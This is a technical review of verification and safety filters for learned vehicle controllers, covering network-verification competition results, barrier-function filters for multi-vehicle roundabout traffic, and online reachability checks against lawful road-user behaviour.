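The safety certificates are closest to the highway problem, because the verifier has to establish forward invariance over a whole range of states. Their networks are tiny and describe systems with two to six state variables. But difficulty doesn't depend on parameter count alone. The winning verifier had no difficulty with the largest network in the table, yet failed in 77 cases on transformers with a two-thousandth as many parameters. Transformers contain more complicated operations than simple on-off neurons, and the organisers had already removed the easy cases from the transformer set.

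No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, mainly because most of those properties are false. In 36 of the 45 cases, a small change to the pixels changes the network's answer.

Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but reduces its performance. For one such image classifier, Ladner and colleagues list an accuracy of 57 percent on ordinary images, but a verifier could confirm for only 35 percent of images that the answer stayed correct under small changes. Even on these networks, α,β-CROWN exceeded the 1,000-second limit per check on about 5 percent of 60,000 checks.

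Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, which placed tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but the problem set is poorly suited to catching false ones because its designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, like those KeYmaera X already produces for the envelope.

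AI now helps write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track. In October 2026, Anthropic announced machine-checked proofs by Claude for 123 open-source libraries. These proofs suggest that AI could do much of the work of proving envelopes and the surrounding code correct, but no proof can make an unsafe network safe or show that the model matches real road conditions.

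### Controllers that see images

The highway networks received exact positions and speeds. A network that drives from camera images is much harder to certify, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a lorry 40 m ahead. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. This second network takes the car's position and ten further numbers that represent variations such as lighting and road texture. The verifier can then check the controller for every value of those ten numbers.

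The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one Prebet and colleagues sought in two ways. It covers a fixed number of time steps, and it is partly statistical. Ma and colleagues verify the controller from $N$ randomly chosen starting states. If a share $s$ of them passes, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

$$s-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

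They used 2,000 states and 95 percent confidence, which makes the square root 0.03. Even if every state passed, the formula would guarantee safety for only 97 percent of starts. For a perfect score, the argument about runs without a crash raises the guarantee to 99.85 percent, but that is still far from what a car needs.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on tasks that included lane keeping, both in a simulator and with a one-tenth-scale model car. The method gave higher safety bounds than three earlier methods. The lane-keeping images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, and those in a drone test were 64 by 64. Ma and colleagues name the low resolution as a limitation.

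The guarantee also assumes that for every real image, the generator can produce one that differs by no more than a fixed amount. This was tested by measuring the average error on a set of test images. But a proof needs a bound on the largest error over all real images, and the average can be low even if the generator cannot reproduce a few scenes at all, such as glare on a wet road.

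## A safety filter around a learned multi-vehicle policy

A network that fails verification can still drive safely if another component checks its actions, as the monitored highway car showed. That car only had to follow another in a single lane. At a roundabout, a dozen vehicles with learned policies may act at once, and each action changes the gaps around several others. A safety filter for such traffic has to check every proposed action, change or replace the unsafe ones, and ensure that the vehicles' corrections do not conflict.

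### Masking, replacement and projection

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort filters by how they intervene. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose a policy would brake with probability 0.1, hold its speed with probability 0.3 and accelerate with probability 0.6. If accelerating is unsafe, the mask removes it and rescales the probability of braking to 0.25 and of holding speed to 0.75.

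Replacement and projection both act after the policy has chosen an action. Replacement substitutes a known safe action if the choice fails the check, while projection changes the choice only as far as necessary to make it safe. For example, if the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² and only values between −6 and −1 m/s² are safe, a replacement filter may brake fully at 6 m/s², whereas projection brakes at 1 m/s². The QPs in the Boston merging controllers are projections. On the highway network, the monitor was a replacement filter and the shield worked as a mask.

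All three need a check that may reject a safe action but never passes an unsafe one. An action passes only if it leads to a safe state that has at least one verified action, which gives recursive feasibility. The check also needs a model that covers everything the real system can do, including disturbances and measurement errors.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a drone flying in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms. The unfiltered policies still violated the safety limits after training had converged, while the filtered ones never did. Replacement earned the highest reward on average. Projection was the hardest to run in practice because it puts the action on the edge of the safe range. That often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and a small rounding error can then make the optimisation problem unsolvable.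 They therefore advise against projection unless an engineer already has a suitable formulation. Neither task involved other agents, so the ranking may not hold in traffic.

### An escape manoeuvre in reserve

A filter can ensure it always has a safe action by keeping a backup policy available, a fixed manoeuvre such as braking that brings the system to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a CBF from such a policy. The safe set contains every state from which the backup would safely reach such a state, and the controller checks whether a state is in this set by simulating the backup. Since the backup always satisfies the constraints, the QP always has a solution.

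*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two replacement filters. Model predictive shielding simulates the policy's action for one time step, followed by the backup. If that sequence is safe, the car carries out the action; otherwise, it starts the backup. The gatekeeper filter instead searches for the longest time the policy can continue before the backup has to take over.

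A filter that judges an action by its backup manoeuvre can be too cautious. In one simulation, a car drove at 10 m/s in a clear lane, and its backup was to move to an empty lane further over, but a vehicle in the lane between blocked the way. Driving straight on was safe, yet the backup CBF and model predictive shielding both made the car change lanes. On average, the policy kept control for 61 percent of the time under the backup CBF and 68 percent under shielding. The policy kept control throughout under gatekeeper, which searched up to 6 s ahead for a later moment to switch to the backup.

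In a second test, a robot had to pass along a narrow corridor while a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through it. The robot could shelter in a side pocket. It reached its goal with gatekeeper, but with the backup CBF or shielding it kept retreating into the pocket and never reached the goal. A drawback of the longer search is that the filter has to predict both the policy and the surrounding traffic further ahead. Kim and colleagues also warn that a poor backup policy or an inaccurate model limits all three methods.

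### Everyone brakes to a standstill

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) extends the idea to many vehicles at once. Its backup-horizon CBF is a projection method. Under the backup policy, every vehicle brakes as hard as it can while steering along the centre of its route.

Every 0.1 s, the filter predicts the vehicles' positions under this manoeuvre until all of them have stopped. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 2.3 s. The positions do not change after all the vehicles have stopped, so this short prediction also covers all later times.

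At each predicted moment, the filter computes a margin $h$ between every two vehicles and between each vehicle and each lane boundary. The margin is the distance minus a required clearance of 10 cm between vehicles and 2 cm at a lane boundary. The filter treats vehicles as rectangles and boundaries as chains of straight segments, because the circles that many other filters use take up too much of a narrow lane.

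The backup value of the current traffic state $x$ is the smallest margin on the way to the standstill:

$$B(x)=\min_{t\ge 1} h(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps of braking. If $B$ is zero or positive for every pair and every boundary, the vehicles can still escape. The filter then permits only actions that lead to a next state with

$$B(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\lambda)\,B(x_k).$$

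The number $\lambda$, greater than 0 and at most 1, sets how much of the backup value the vehicles may use up in one step. The filter searches the permitted actions for the one closest to the policy's choice.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, with a margin of 10 m. In the filter's model, full braking at 6 m/s² takes 8.84 m, so the backup value is 1.16 m. With $\lambda=0.5$, the next backup value must be at least 0.58 m. If the car holds its speed for one step, it covers 1 m and still needs 8.84 m to stop, which leaves only 0.16 m. The filter therefore makes it brake at about 2.5 m/s². Model predictive shielding would let the car hold its speed for that step, because 0.16 m is still positive, and then apply the full 6 m/s² in the next step.

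A filter that looks only one step ahead would act much later. It applies the same rule to the current margin instead of the backup value, so a car may hold its speed as long as each step uses at most a fraction $\lambda$ of that margin. At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.4 m per step. The filter therefore first requires braking at a margin of 2.8 m with $\lambda=0.5$, and at 13.9 m with $\lambda=0.1$. The car needs about 16 m to stop, so braking starts too late in both cases.

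The backup-horizon condition avoids this and gives recursive feasibility. If the backup value is non-negative now, full braking is permitted, because it keeps the vehicles on the predicted path, where no margin is smaller than $B(x_k)$. Any other permitted action keeps the next backup value non-negative, so full braking is permitted again at the next step. Full braking satisfies the conditions for every pair and every boundary at once, so the conditions cannot conflict. By induction, the filter always has a solution and no collision occurs at any time step.

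The method still tests safety using the backup, so a car that could clear a crossing by accelerating fails the test if braking would leave it in the path of another car that cannot stop in time.

### One gap, two vehicles

The condition for a pair depends on what both vehicles do. Xu and colleagues want each vehicle to compute its own action, although a central computer could choose all the actions together. Every vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step, so each vehicle in a pair can calculate both braking predictions. The two vehicles then each take a share of the space they may use up.

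Let $d_t$ be the distance between the two braking predictions after $t$ steps, and $\varepsilon$ the required clearance. The space available at that moment is

$$\eta_t=d_t-\varepsilon-(1-\lambda)B(x_k).$$

Each vehicle may come closer to the other than its own braking prediction does, but only by up to its share of $\eta_t$, and the shares add up to one. For example, if the predictions are 1.6 m apart, the clearance is 0.1 m, the backup value is 1 m and $\lambda=0.5$, the two vehicles can use 1 m between them. If one has a share of three quarters, it may use 0.75 m and the other 0.25 m. Whatever they choose, at least 0.6 m remains, which is the clearance plus half the backup value, as the condition for the pair requires.

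The rule for setting the shares gives more to the vehicle that approaches the other:

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}+\ell}{f_{ij}+f_{ji}+2\ell},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is how far vehicle $j$ lies ahead of vehicle $i$, or zero if it is not ahead, and $\ell$ is 4.6 m, the length of a car. If one car follows another with 20 m between their centres, the rear car gets 84 percent. An even split would waste space on the front car, which is moving away and cannot use it. The proof works for any shares that add up to one, so a bad choice costs efficiency and not safety.

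Both vehicles must measure their movements along the same line, which they fix in advance from the braking predictions. An earlier method gave each vehicle half and compared it with the other's predicted braking position, but neither vehicle has to follow that prediction. If both depart from it and turn at the same time, they can end up closer together than either calculation allowed.

The resulting optimisation problem has nonlinear constraints, so each vehicle solves a simplified QP and checks the answer against the exact conditions. If the check fails, the vehicle retries up to three times and then falls back to full braking, which always meets the conditions. This addresses the numerical problems that Krasowski and colleagues found in projection methods, because the guarantee depends on the exact check rather than the solver.

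### The same reckless policies under different filters

For the comparison, Xu and colleagues took ten policies from an early stage of training, when they drove fast and collided often. They ran each policy on models of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, with 16 and 12 vehicles respectively. Each policy had been trained on only one of the two maps. They tested each filter in 60 runs, each simulating one minute. In the table, a run loses its guarantee if the backup value ever becomes negative, and fallbacks are the number of switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps.

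| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks | Vehicles reaching their exit per second | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | none | 0.87 | none |
| One step ahead, weakest of five | 1.22 | 60 | not given | 0.75 | 4.7 ms |
| One step ahead, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 | not given | 0.91 | 8.0 ms |
| One step ahead, best of five | 0.25 | 60 | not given | 1.12 | 15.8 ms |
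| Backup CBF with fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 15.5 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 ms |
| Backup horizon, even split | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 | 14.2 ms |
| Backup horizon, centralised | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 ms |
| Backup horizon, decentralised | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 ms |

Whether a filter prevented collisions depended on how far ahead it looked. All five one-step filters had collisions, and every collision followed a step at which the QP had no solution. One of these filters used the exact shapes of the vehicles and still had 0.61 collisions per km. A backup-horizon filter with simplified shapes had no collisions, although it fell back to full braking about twice as often as the version with exact shapes.

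The case against simple replacement is weaker than the fallback figures suggest. Model predictive shielding was equally safe and slightly faster to compute, and it let almost as many vehicles through. It applied full braking 20 times as often, which must make the ride unpleasant, but the comparison did not measure comfort.

The zero collisions come from 14 vehicle-hours of driving, which is weak evidence on its own, and the proof strengthens it a lot but only for the model. The simulator moves the vehicles by the same equations and in the same 0.1 s steps that the filter uses for its predictions, so the test can reveal mistakes in the proof or the code but not differences between the model and real cars. A brake that responds 0.2 s late adds 2.8 m to the stopping distance at 50 km/h, far more than the 10 cm clearance. The proof also covers only the moments when the filter runs, and two cars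 driving towards each other, each at 50 km/h, get 2.8 m closer between runs.

Computing time is the main reason to prefer the decentralised filter to the centralised one. On the roundabout with 2 to 50 vehicles, the centralised filter exceeded the available 0.1 s with 20 or more vehicles. With a processor for each vehicle, the decentralised filter's average computing time rose only from 3.3 to 8.0 ms. Each vehicle only has to consider others it could reach before both have stopped, and dense traffic moves slowly, so few are within reach. Even with 50 vehicles, no vehicle had more than 12 others within reach. Decentralising the filter reduced the vehicles' average speed by at most 5 percent.

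### Rewards from the barrier condition

A filter corrects a policy's unsafe actions, but the policy keeps proposing them and depends on the corrections. The barrier condition can also shape the policy during training. In *Beyond Safety Filtering* (May 2026), Xu and Alrifaee turn the one-step condition into a reward. At each training step, they evaluate the condition using the actions of all the vehicles. There is no penalty if the condition holds; otherwise, the penalty grows with the size of the violation, up to a limit.

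The simulated tests used a four-way intersection and vehicles about the size of model cars. Each 60-second run earned one point for each vehicle that reached its exit, minus one for each collision and a small deduction for harsh driving. The control barrier function (CBF) reward has one threshold that an engineer has to tune, while the usual rewards, which penalise short distances or a short time to collision, each have two.

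| Training reward | Mean score over all settings | Spread (standard deviation) | Best score | Filter correction needed by the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The large differences in mean score depend on which settings Xu and Alrifaee chose to test. With its best setting, the time-to-collision reward came within about 10 percent of the CBF reward. The main benefit of the CBF reward is therefore that it is easier to tune. The trained policy has no safety guarantee on the road, because nothing checks its actions there.

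The November study suggests that the one-step condition also covers too short a horizon to work well as a reward, because it penalises an action only when a violation is imminent. Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three rewards and tested them without a filter. On the training map, the policies had 0.86 collisions per km with the time-to-collision reward, 0.71 with the one-step CBF reward and 0.05 with a reward based on the backup value. On the other map, the figures were 1.27, 1.61 and 0.59. The backup-value reward, which covers a longer horizon, greatly reduced collisions, but its policies still had more than one every 2 km on the unfamiliar map.

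### Training with the filter switched on

A policy can adapt to a new road by practising there, but in ordinary training it learns to avoid collisions by having them. With the filter, the vehicles carry out corrected actions instead. But if the filter turns many different bad actions into the same safe one, they all get the same reward, which doesn't show which was less bad. Xu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how much the filter changed the vehicle's speed and steering. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, a penalty for each intervention also gave the best results.

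Xu and colleagues trained each of the ten reckless policies for another 100 rounds on both maps. No collisions occurred during training with the backup-horizon filter, compared with 2.29 per km during training without a filter on the original reward. They then tested the policies with the filter switched off. Collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per km after training with the filter, but only to 0.59 after training without one on the original reward. With the filter-trained policies, more vehicles also reached their exits than before, so these policies had not simply learned to stop.

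When the filter was switched on again, it changed 6.1 percent of actions instead of 13.7 percent, and fallbacks to full braking dropped from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 vehicle-steps. Training with model predictive shielding also ended at 0.04 collisions per km, so the policies learned just as well from simple replacement. But that is still one collision every 25 km, so only the filter can justify a claim of safety.

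*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that training a policy behind a safety filter need not make it worse at its task, a common worry because the filter restricts exploration. If the filter is permissive enough, the best policy under it eventually achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. A filter that forbids safe manoeuvres, as cautious backup-based filters do, can still permanently limit performance, so the practical advice is to train and drive with the most permissive filter available.

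### Replacing 1,264 human drivers

Xu and colleagues also compared the filtered policies with human drivers. They selected 112 periods with only cars and vans from drone recordings of the Aachen roundabout, totalling 1,264 vehicles and 115 km of driving. In the simulation, a controlled vehicle replaced each human-driven one, entering at the same time and speed and following the same route.

No vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary. The median travel time fell 14 percent, from 12.0 s to 10.3 s. Only 2.0 percent of vehicles stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8 percent of the human drivers. The ride was much rougher, with a median jerk of 3.66 m/s³ instead of 0.94, because neither the reward nor the filter penalises jerk.

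About 90 percent of the time saved came before the vehicles joined the ring, because they accepted smaller gaps than human drivers did. A human driver had an even chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 3.9 s away, while the controlled vehicles had an even chance at 1.4 s. In one case, a vehicle entered so close in front of another that the second had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The human driver in the recording had waited 5.4 s at the same spot for three cars to pass.

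The filter contains no rule about right of way and permits every entry that leaves an escape. Forcing a car on the ring to brake can reduce the total delay, but traffic law requires entering cars to give way, and other drivers expect them to. The 14 percent is therefore what fully connected traffic could gain by dropping the priority rule, and the same gain should not be expected for a single automated car among human drivers. Driving 115 km without a collision is very little evidence of safety.

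### Late and lost messages

The proof assumes that every message arrives without delay, because the two vehicles in a pair must agree on the line along which they measure and on the space they divide. If one vehicle uses an outdated position, they may divide different amounts of space, and their shares can add up to more than the space available.

Standard safety messages are sent 0.1 s apart. At 50 km/h, a position that old is wrong by 1.4 m, again far more than the 10 cm clearance. The receiving vehicle can correct much of that error by extrapolating, but not if the sender has just braked. Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic point out that radio has one clear advantage over cameras, which is that messages can still get through when a lorry blocks the view.

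*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) offers a partial solution for cars whose commands take effect late. Its filter predicts the state the car will be in when a command takes effect and applies the barrier condition to that state. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, this restored the car's delay-free response. The filter also tolerated a delay estimate that was half the true value.

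Random losses are harder because no finite margin covers an unlimited run of missing messages. For linear systems, *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) includes both the delay and the probability of data loss in the barrier condition, which guarantees a minimum probability of staying safe rather than certainty. According to *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026), most earlier safety studies either assumed reliable channels or ignored delay, and nobody had designed safety controllers for delay and loss together in systems with polynomial dynamics.

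These problems can grow when a policy moves from simulation to physical cars. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a learned policy without a filter on 1:18-scale cars. The policy had trained in simulation with four cars that responded instantly and without noise. The real cars had slow motors and noisy sensors, and a ceiling camera located them imperfectly. With five cars, collisions were so frequent that the team had to intervene repeatedly, so the main tests used only three. The backup-horizon filter has not yet been tested under such conditions, but Xu and colleagues plan to test it in their laboratory.

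### One human driver

The filter was designed for traffic in which every vehicle is automated and cooperates, with no pedestrians or cyclists. If one vehicle has a human driver, even CAVs that measure its position and speed perfectly don't receive its route, which they need for the braking prediction. Even if they guess the route correctly, the proof no longer holds.

The first half of the argument still holds in mixed traffic. As long as the backup value is not negative, each CAV has a permitted action, because full braking satisfies that CAV's own conditions whatever the other vehicles do. The second half adds the limits of two vehicles together to show that the gap between them will be large enough at the next step, which fails if one of them has a human driver who doesn't observe such a limit.

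In the example with predictions 1.6 m apart, the CAV may use up to 0.75 m of the gap and the other vehicle up to 0.25 m. A human driver at 10 m/s who accelerates at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second, instead of braking at 6 m/s², moves their stopping point forward by 1.5 m. If the CAV also uses its full 0.75 m and both vehicles are heading for the same spot, the new predictions overlap by 0.65 m. The backup value is then negative and full braking by every vehicle no longer keeps them apart, so the induction cannot continue.

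How much this matters depends on where the human driver is. For a car ahead in the same lane, hard braking is the worst case, so predicting it is cautious. The prediction then resembles the worst-case following distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and it holds as long as the human cannot brake harder than assumed. For a car behind or on a crossing path, hard braking is the best case, and the standstill at the end of the prediction is safe only if the driver behind stops too.

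At the roundabout, the filter lets a CAV enter 1.4 s ahead of a circulating car because that car can brake. A human driver in that car has the right of way and has received no message about the CAV's plan. If the driver reacts slowly, the CAV may already be on the ring when its filter detects that no escape is left.

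## Checking each plan against every lawful move of human drivers

The roundabout filter of Xu and colleagues works only if every vehicle keeps to its share of a gap, which a human driver will not do. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) bases its guarantee on traffic law instead. Its check sits between the planner and the controller that steers and brakes. The check works with any planner, learned or not, and needs no messages from other vehicles. It computes every position that other road users could lawfully reach, and the car may follow a new plan only if it also has an emergency manoeuvre that avoids all those positions. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports tests of an earlier version on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

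### Where a driver can be in two seconds

The check starts from reachable sets. A road user's reachable set contains every state $x$ they could be in at time $t$:

$$R(t)=\{\,x(t) : x(0)\in X_0,\; u(\tau)\in U \text{ for all } 0\le\tau\le t\,\}.$$

$X_0$ contains every position and speed that fits the measurement, and $U$ contains every control action $u$ that the model permits.

Suppose a human is driving at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Under full braking, the car stops after 1.9 s and 14 m. Under full acceleration, it travels 36 m in 2 s. After 2 s, its front bumper can therefore be anywhere from 14 to 36 m ahead of where it is now. If the sensors measure position only to within 0.5 m and speed only to within 0.5 m/s, the range widens to between 12.6 and 37.5 m.

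Traffic rules shrink this set. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) assumes that drivers exceed the speed limit by at most 20 percent. With a limit of 50 km/h, the driver in the example can accelerate only to 60 km/h (16.7 m/s).

| Time | Nearest position | Farthest, no speed limit | Farthest, limit of 50 km/h plus 20 percent |
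|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 11 m | 16.5 m | 16.2 m |
| 2 s | 14 m | 36 m | 33 m |
| 4 s | 14 m | 84 m | 66 m |

Lane rules exclude far more of the positions a car could reach. If a car could accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction, after 2 s it could be anywhere within 16 m of the point it would reach at constant speed. This circle covers about 800 m² and extends more than four lane widths to either side. On a road with one lane each way, the rules against leaving the road and using the oncoming lane reduce it to a strip 3.5 m wide. The speed limit shortens the strip to 19 m, leaving an area of about 66 m².

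Pek and colleagues take their rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. Drivers may not reverse, and they must keep a safe distance when they follow the automated car or merge in front of it. Pedestrians may use crossings. Away from crossings, the model allows pedestrians walking towards the road to cross it roughly at right angles, and those walking beside it to step onto a narrow strip at its edge.

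Koschi computes several simple sets of positions, such as one from the acceleration limit and one from the lanes, and keeps only the positions that belong to all of them. Each set contains every lawful position, so their overlap does too. If an engineer leaves out a rule, the overlap gets larger and the car drives more cautiously but no less safely. Adding a rule that people break is dangerous, however, because it removes positions where they may be.

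The method also covers road users that the sensors cannot detect. Koschi places an imaginary road user wherever a real one could be hidden and predicts its movements in the same way. At a simulated junction with a sensor range of 33 m, this added three moving vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles.

### One cycle of the check

The planner proposes a trajectory several seconds long. The method checks only the beginning, which lasted 0.6 s in the 2020 tests, because the sets grow so quickly that the whole trajectory would often fail. It then computes an emergency manoeuvre, called a fail-safe trajectory, that starts where the checked part ends and must bring the car to a standstill in a place where it may stop, such as the right-hand lane well away from a junction.

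Both parts must satisfy

$$\operatorname{occ}(x(t))\cap O(t)=\varnothing,$$

where $\operatorname{occ}(x(t))$ is the ground the automated car covers and $O(t)$ is all the ground that others could lawfully cover, plus everything off the road. If the program finds both parts in time, the car adopts the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the last verified plan, which leads into that plan's own fail-safe trajectory. The car returns to normal driving as soon as a later plan passes.

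Suppose a CAV on a ramp is level with the human driver from the example, also travelling at 15 m/s, and its planner proposes changing lanes 2 s from now. Distances are measured forward from the current position of the human's front bumper. To enter ahead, the CAV's rear bumper must be beyond 33 m when it changes lanes. To enter behind, its front bumper must be short of 9 m, if the human's car is 5 m long. At constant speed the CAV's front bumper will be at 30 m, so the plan meets neither condition.

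The CAV can keep driving along the ramp as long as it has room to stop there. It covers 9 m in the next 0.6 s and needs another 22.5 m to stop, braking at 5 m/s². Once less than 31.5 m of ramp remains, it has to start braking unless a plan for entering the highway has passed the check.

The safety proof is an induction over these cycles. The car starts from a safe standstill and moves off only with a verified plan. If the next plan passes verification, the car has a new fail-safe trajectory. If the plan fails, the old trajectory is still collision-free, because the earlier prediction already included everything other road users could lawfully have done since. The car therefore always has a way to stop and remain stopped.

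Pek and colleagues call this property legal safety, meaning that the car causes no collision as long as other road users obey the modelled rules. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every relevant road user not hidden from view, with errors within known bounds. It covers only discrete time steps and a car that follows its trajectory exactly. Pek and colleagues refer to a separate method for the time between steps and for control errors.

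Other definitions of safety are less strict. Passive safety, a concept from robotics, only requires the vehicle to be standing still when a collision occurs. Koschi considers this unsuitable for roads, because a car could satisfy it by stopping where the driver behind cannot avoid a collision. "Not-at-fault" driving also lets the car stop anywhere. Legal safety restricts where the car may stop, but still relies on the driver behind to keep a lawful distance.

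### The last moment to escape

An emergency manoeuvre that starts too early interrupts the planner unnecessarily. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff (2021) therefore search for the last point on the intended trajectory from which an escape is still guaranteed, and start the fail-safe trajectory there.

They use two tests for this. A car can escape by braking if it keeps a worst-case following distance like that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It can escape by swerving if it has time to move fully into the next lane, which takes

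$$t_{\text{eva}}=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}}+\delta,$$

where $d$ is the sideways distance, $a$ the sideways acceleration and $\delta$ the reaction time of the steering. With the limits from their experiments (3.5 m, 8 m/s² and 0.3 s), swerving takes 1.24 s. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s then needs 18.5 m to swerve. To stop, it needs 32.6 m, because the experiments limited braking to 4 m/s². Swerving can therefore start later, but only if the next lane is free of every position that others could lawfully reach.

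To compute the manoeuvre quickly, Pek and Althoff split it into motion along the road and motion across it. Each part becomes a convex optimisation problem, which solvers can handle fast and without getting stuck on a poor solution. The safe distance depends on the square of the speed, which does not fit this form, so they approximate the distance with straight-line segments that never underestimate it.

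They ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series and describe three scenarios in detail. In the first, they used a planner built to drive dangerously, which weaved and chose speeds at random. It accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to the obstacle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. In the second, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. In the third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement into the lane was simulated. The check took 13 to 26 ms in these scenarios, and the BMW remained safe in all 127 experiments.

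These runs show that a real car can follow the computed manoeuvres at the limits of comfort, with sideways accelerations of up to 4.8 m/s². They do not test the prediction much, since the researchers programmed the simulated road users themselves. Koschi describes a car park test with a real pedestrian and a BMW travelling at 2 m/s. The car stopped while the pedestrian blocked its path and drove on once the path was clear.

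### Planners that ignore traffic

Pek and colleagues tested the check by placing a simulated automated car among road users recorded in city traffic. Each cycle took 177 ms on average.

In the first scene, the car had to turn left across oncoming vehicles and a cycle lane. From 2.4 s, no plan for the turn passed verification, because none guaranteed that the car would clear the junction before the oncoming traffic arrived. The fail-safe trajectory stopped the car at the edge of the junction. At 5.4 s, after the cyclist had gone by, a plan passed verification and the car turned ahead of the next oncoming vehicle.

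In the second scene, a pedestrian looking at a phone walked into the road. Pek and colleagues had relaxed the rules for this pedestrian in advance, so the prediction included crossing the road. Three plans in a row failed, the car slowed under its first fail-safe trajectory, and the pedestrian crossed safely. With the usual rules, the prediction might have left out part of the pedestrian's movement.

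They repeated both scenes with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users to represent a reinforcement learning policy that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. The check kept this planner safe in both scenes, but the ride was rougher. Before the left turn, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and then waited for less than 2 s. In the pedestrian scene, control switched back and forth between the planner and the fail-safe trajectories, yet the car averaged 6.4 m/s, compared with 6.1 m/s for a planner that predicted other road users' movements.

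In numerical experiments, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also added the check to a reinforcement learning policy for lane changes. The car carried out only verified trajectories. As with other safety filters, a badly trained policy makes the ride slower and less comfortable but does not weaken the guarantee.

A third recorded scene is closer to a highway merge. The car was planning to change lanes in front of a faster vehicle, which did not yet have to keep a safe distance and could lawfully speed up. The fail-safe trajectory would have returned the car to its own lane. At 1.2 s, the gap was large enough for the lane change to pass the check, and the car never needed to go back. A car on a ramp cannot return to its lane once the lane ends, so it has to brake earlier or find a larger gap.

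### Seventeen kilometres around Munich

Pek and Althoff measured how often the check would intervene, because a check that rejects most plans would be useless even if it were safe. They recorded a human driving a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich four times in afternoon traffic, then ran the check on the recordings, treating the human's driving as the intended plan. On average, prediction took 20 ms and fail-safe planning took 16 ms.

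Pek and Althoff report that 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6 percent) failed in the drive with the most interventions. Drives lasted 23 minutes on average. If this one did too, and the checks were evenly spaced, the car would have spent about 23 seconds under fail-safe trajectories. They examined each failure by hand.

| Reason for the failure | Number | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
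| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | false alarm |
| Solver found no trajectory although one existed | 14 | false alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | false alarm |

Most of the false alarms occurred because the prediction lacked right-of-way rules, which engineers can add. It therefore included oncoming cars turning across the automated car's path when they should have waited. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30 percent.

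The 1.6 percent rate is encouraging, but it comes from an easy route where the human usually had the right of way, and the recorded traffic could not respond to the interventions. On a real road, braking for a false alarm affects the drivers behind and changes the car's position for the next check. The rate could be much higher for a car that has to force its way into dense traffic from a ramp.

Koschi used the same four drives to count how often real road users broke the modelled rules. The program had to relax the 20 percent speeding allowance for 0.2 percent of detected motor vehicles and the 2 m/s speed limit for pedestrians in 5.8 percent of cases. For 31 percent of cyclists, it had to drop the lane and road rules altogether. Koschi attributes most violations to measurement errors and gaps in the map, but some were real, and joggers also run faster than 2 m/s.

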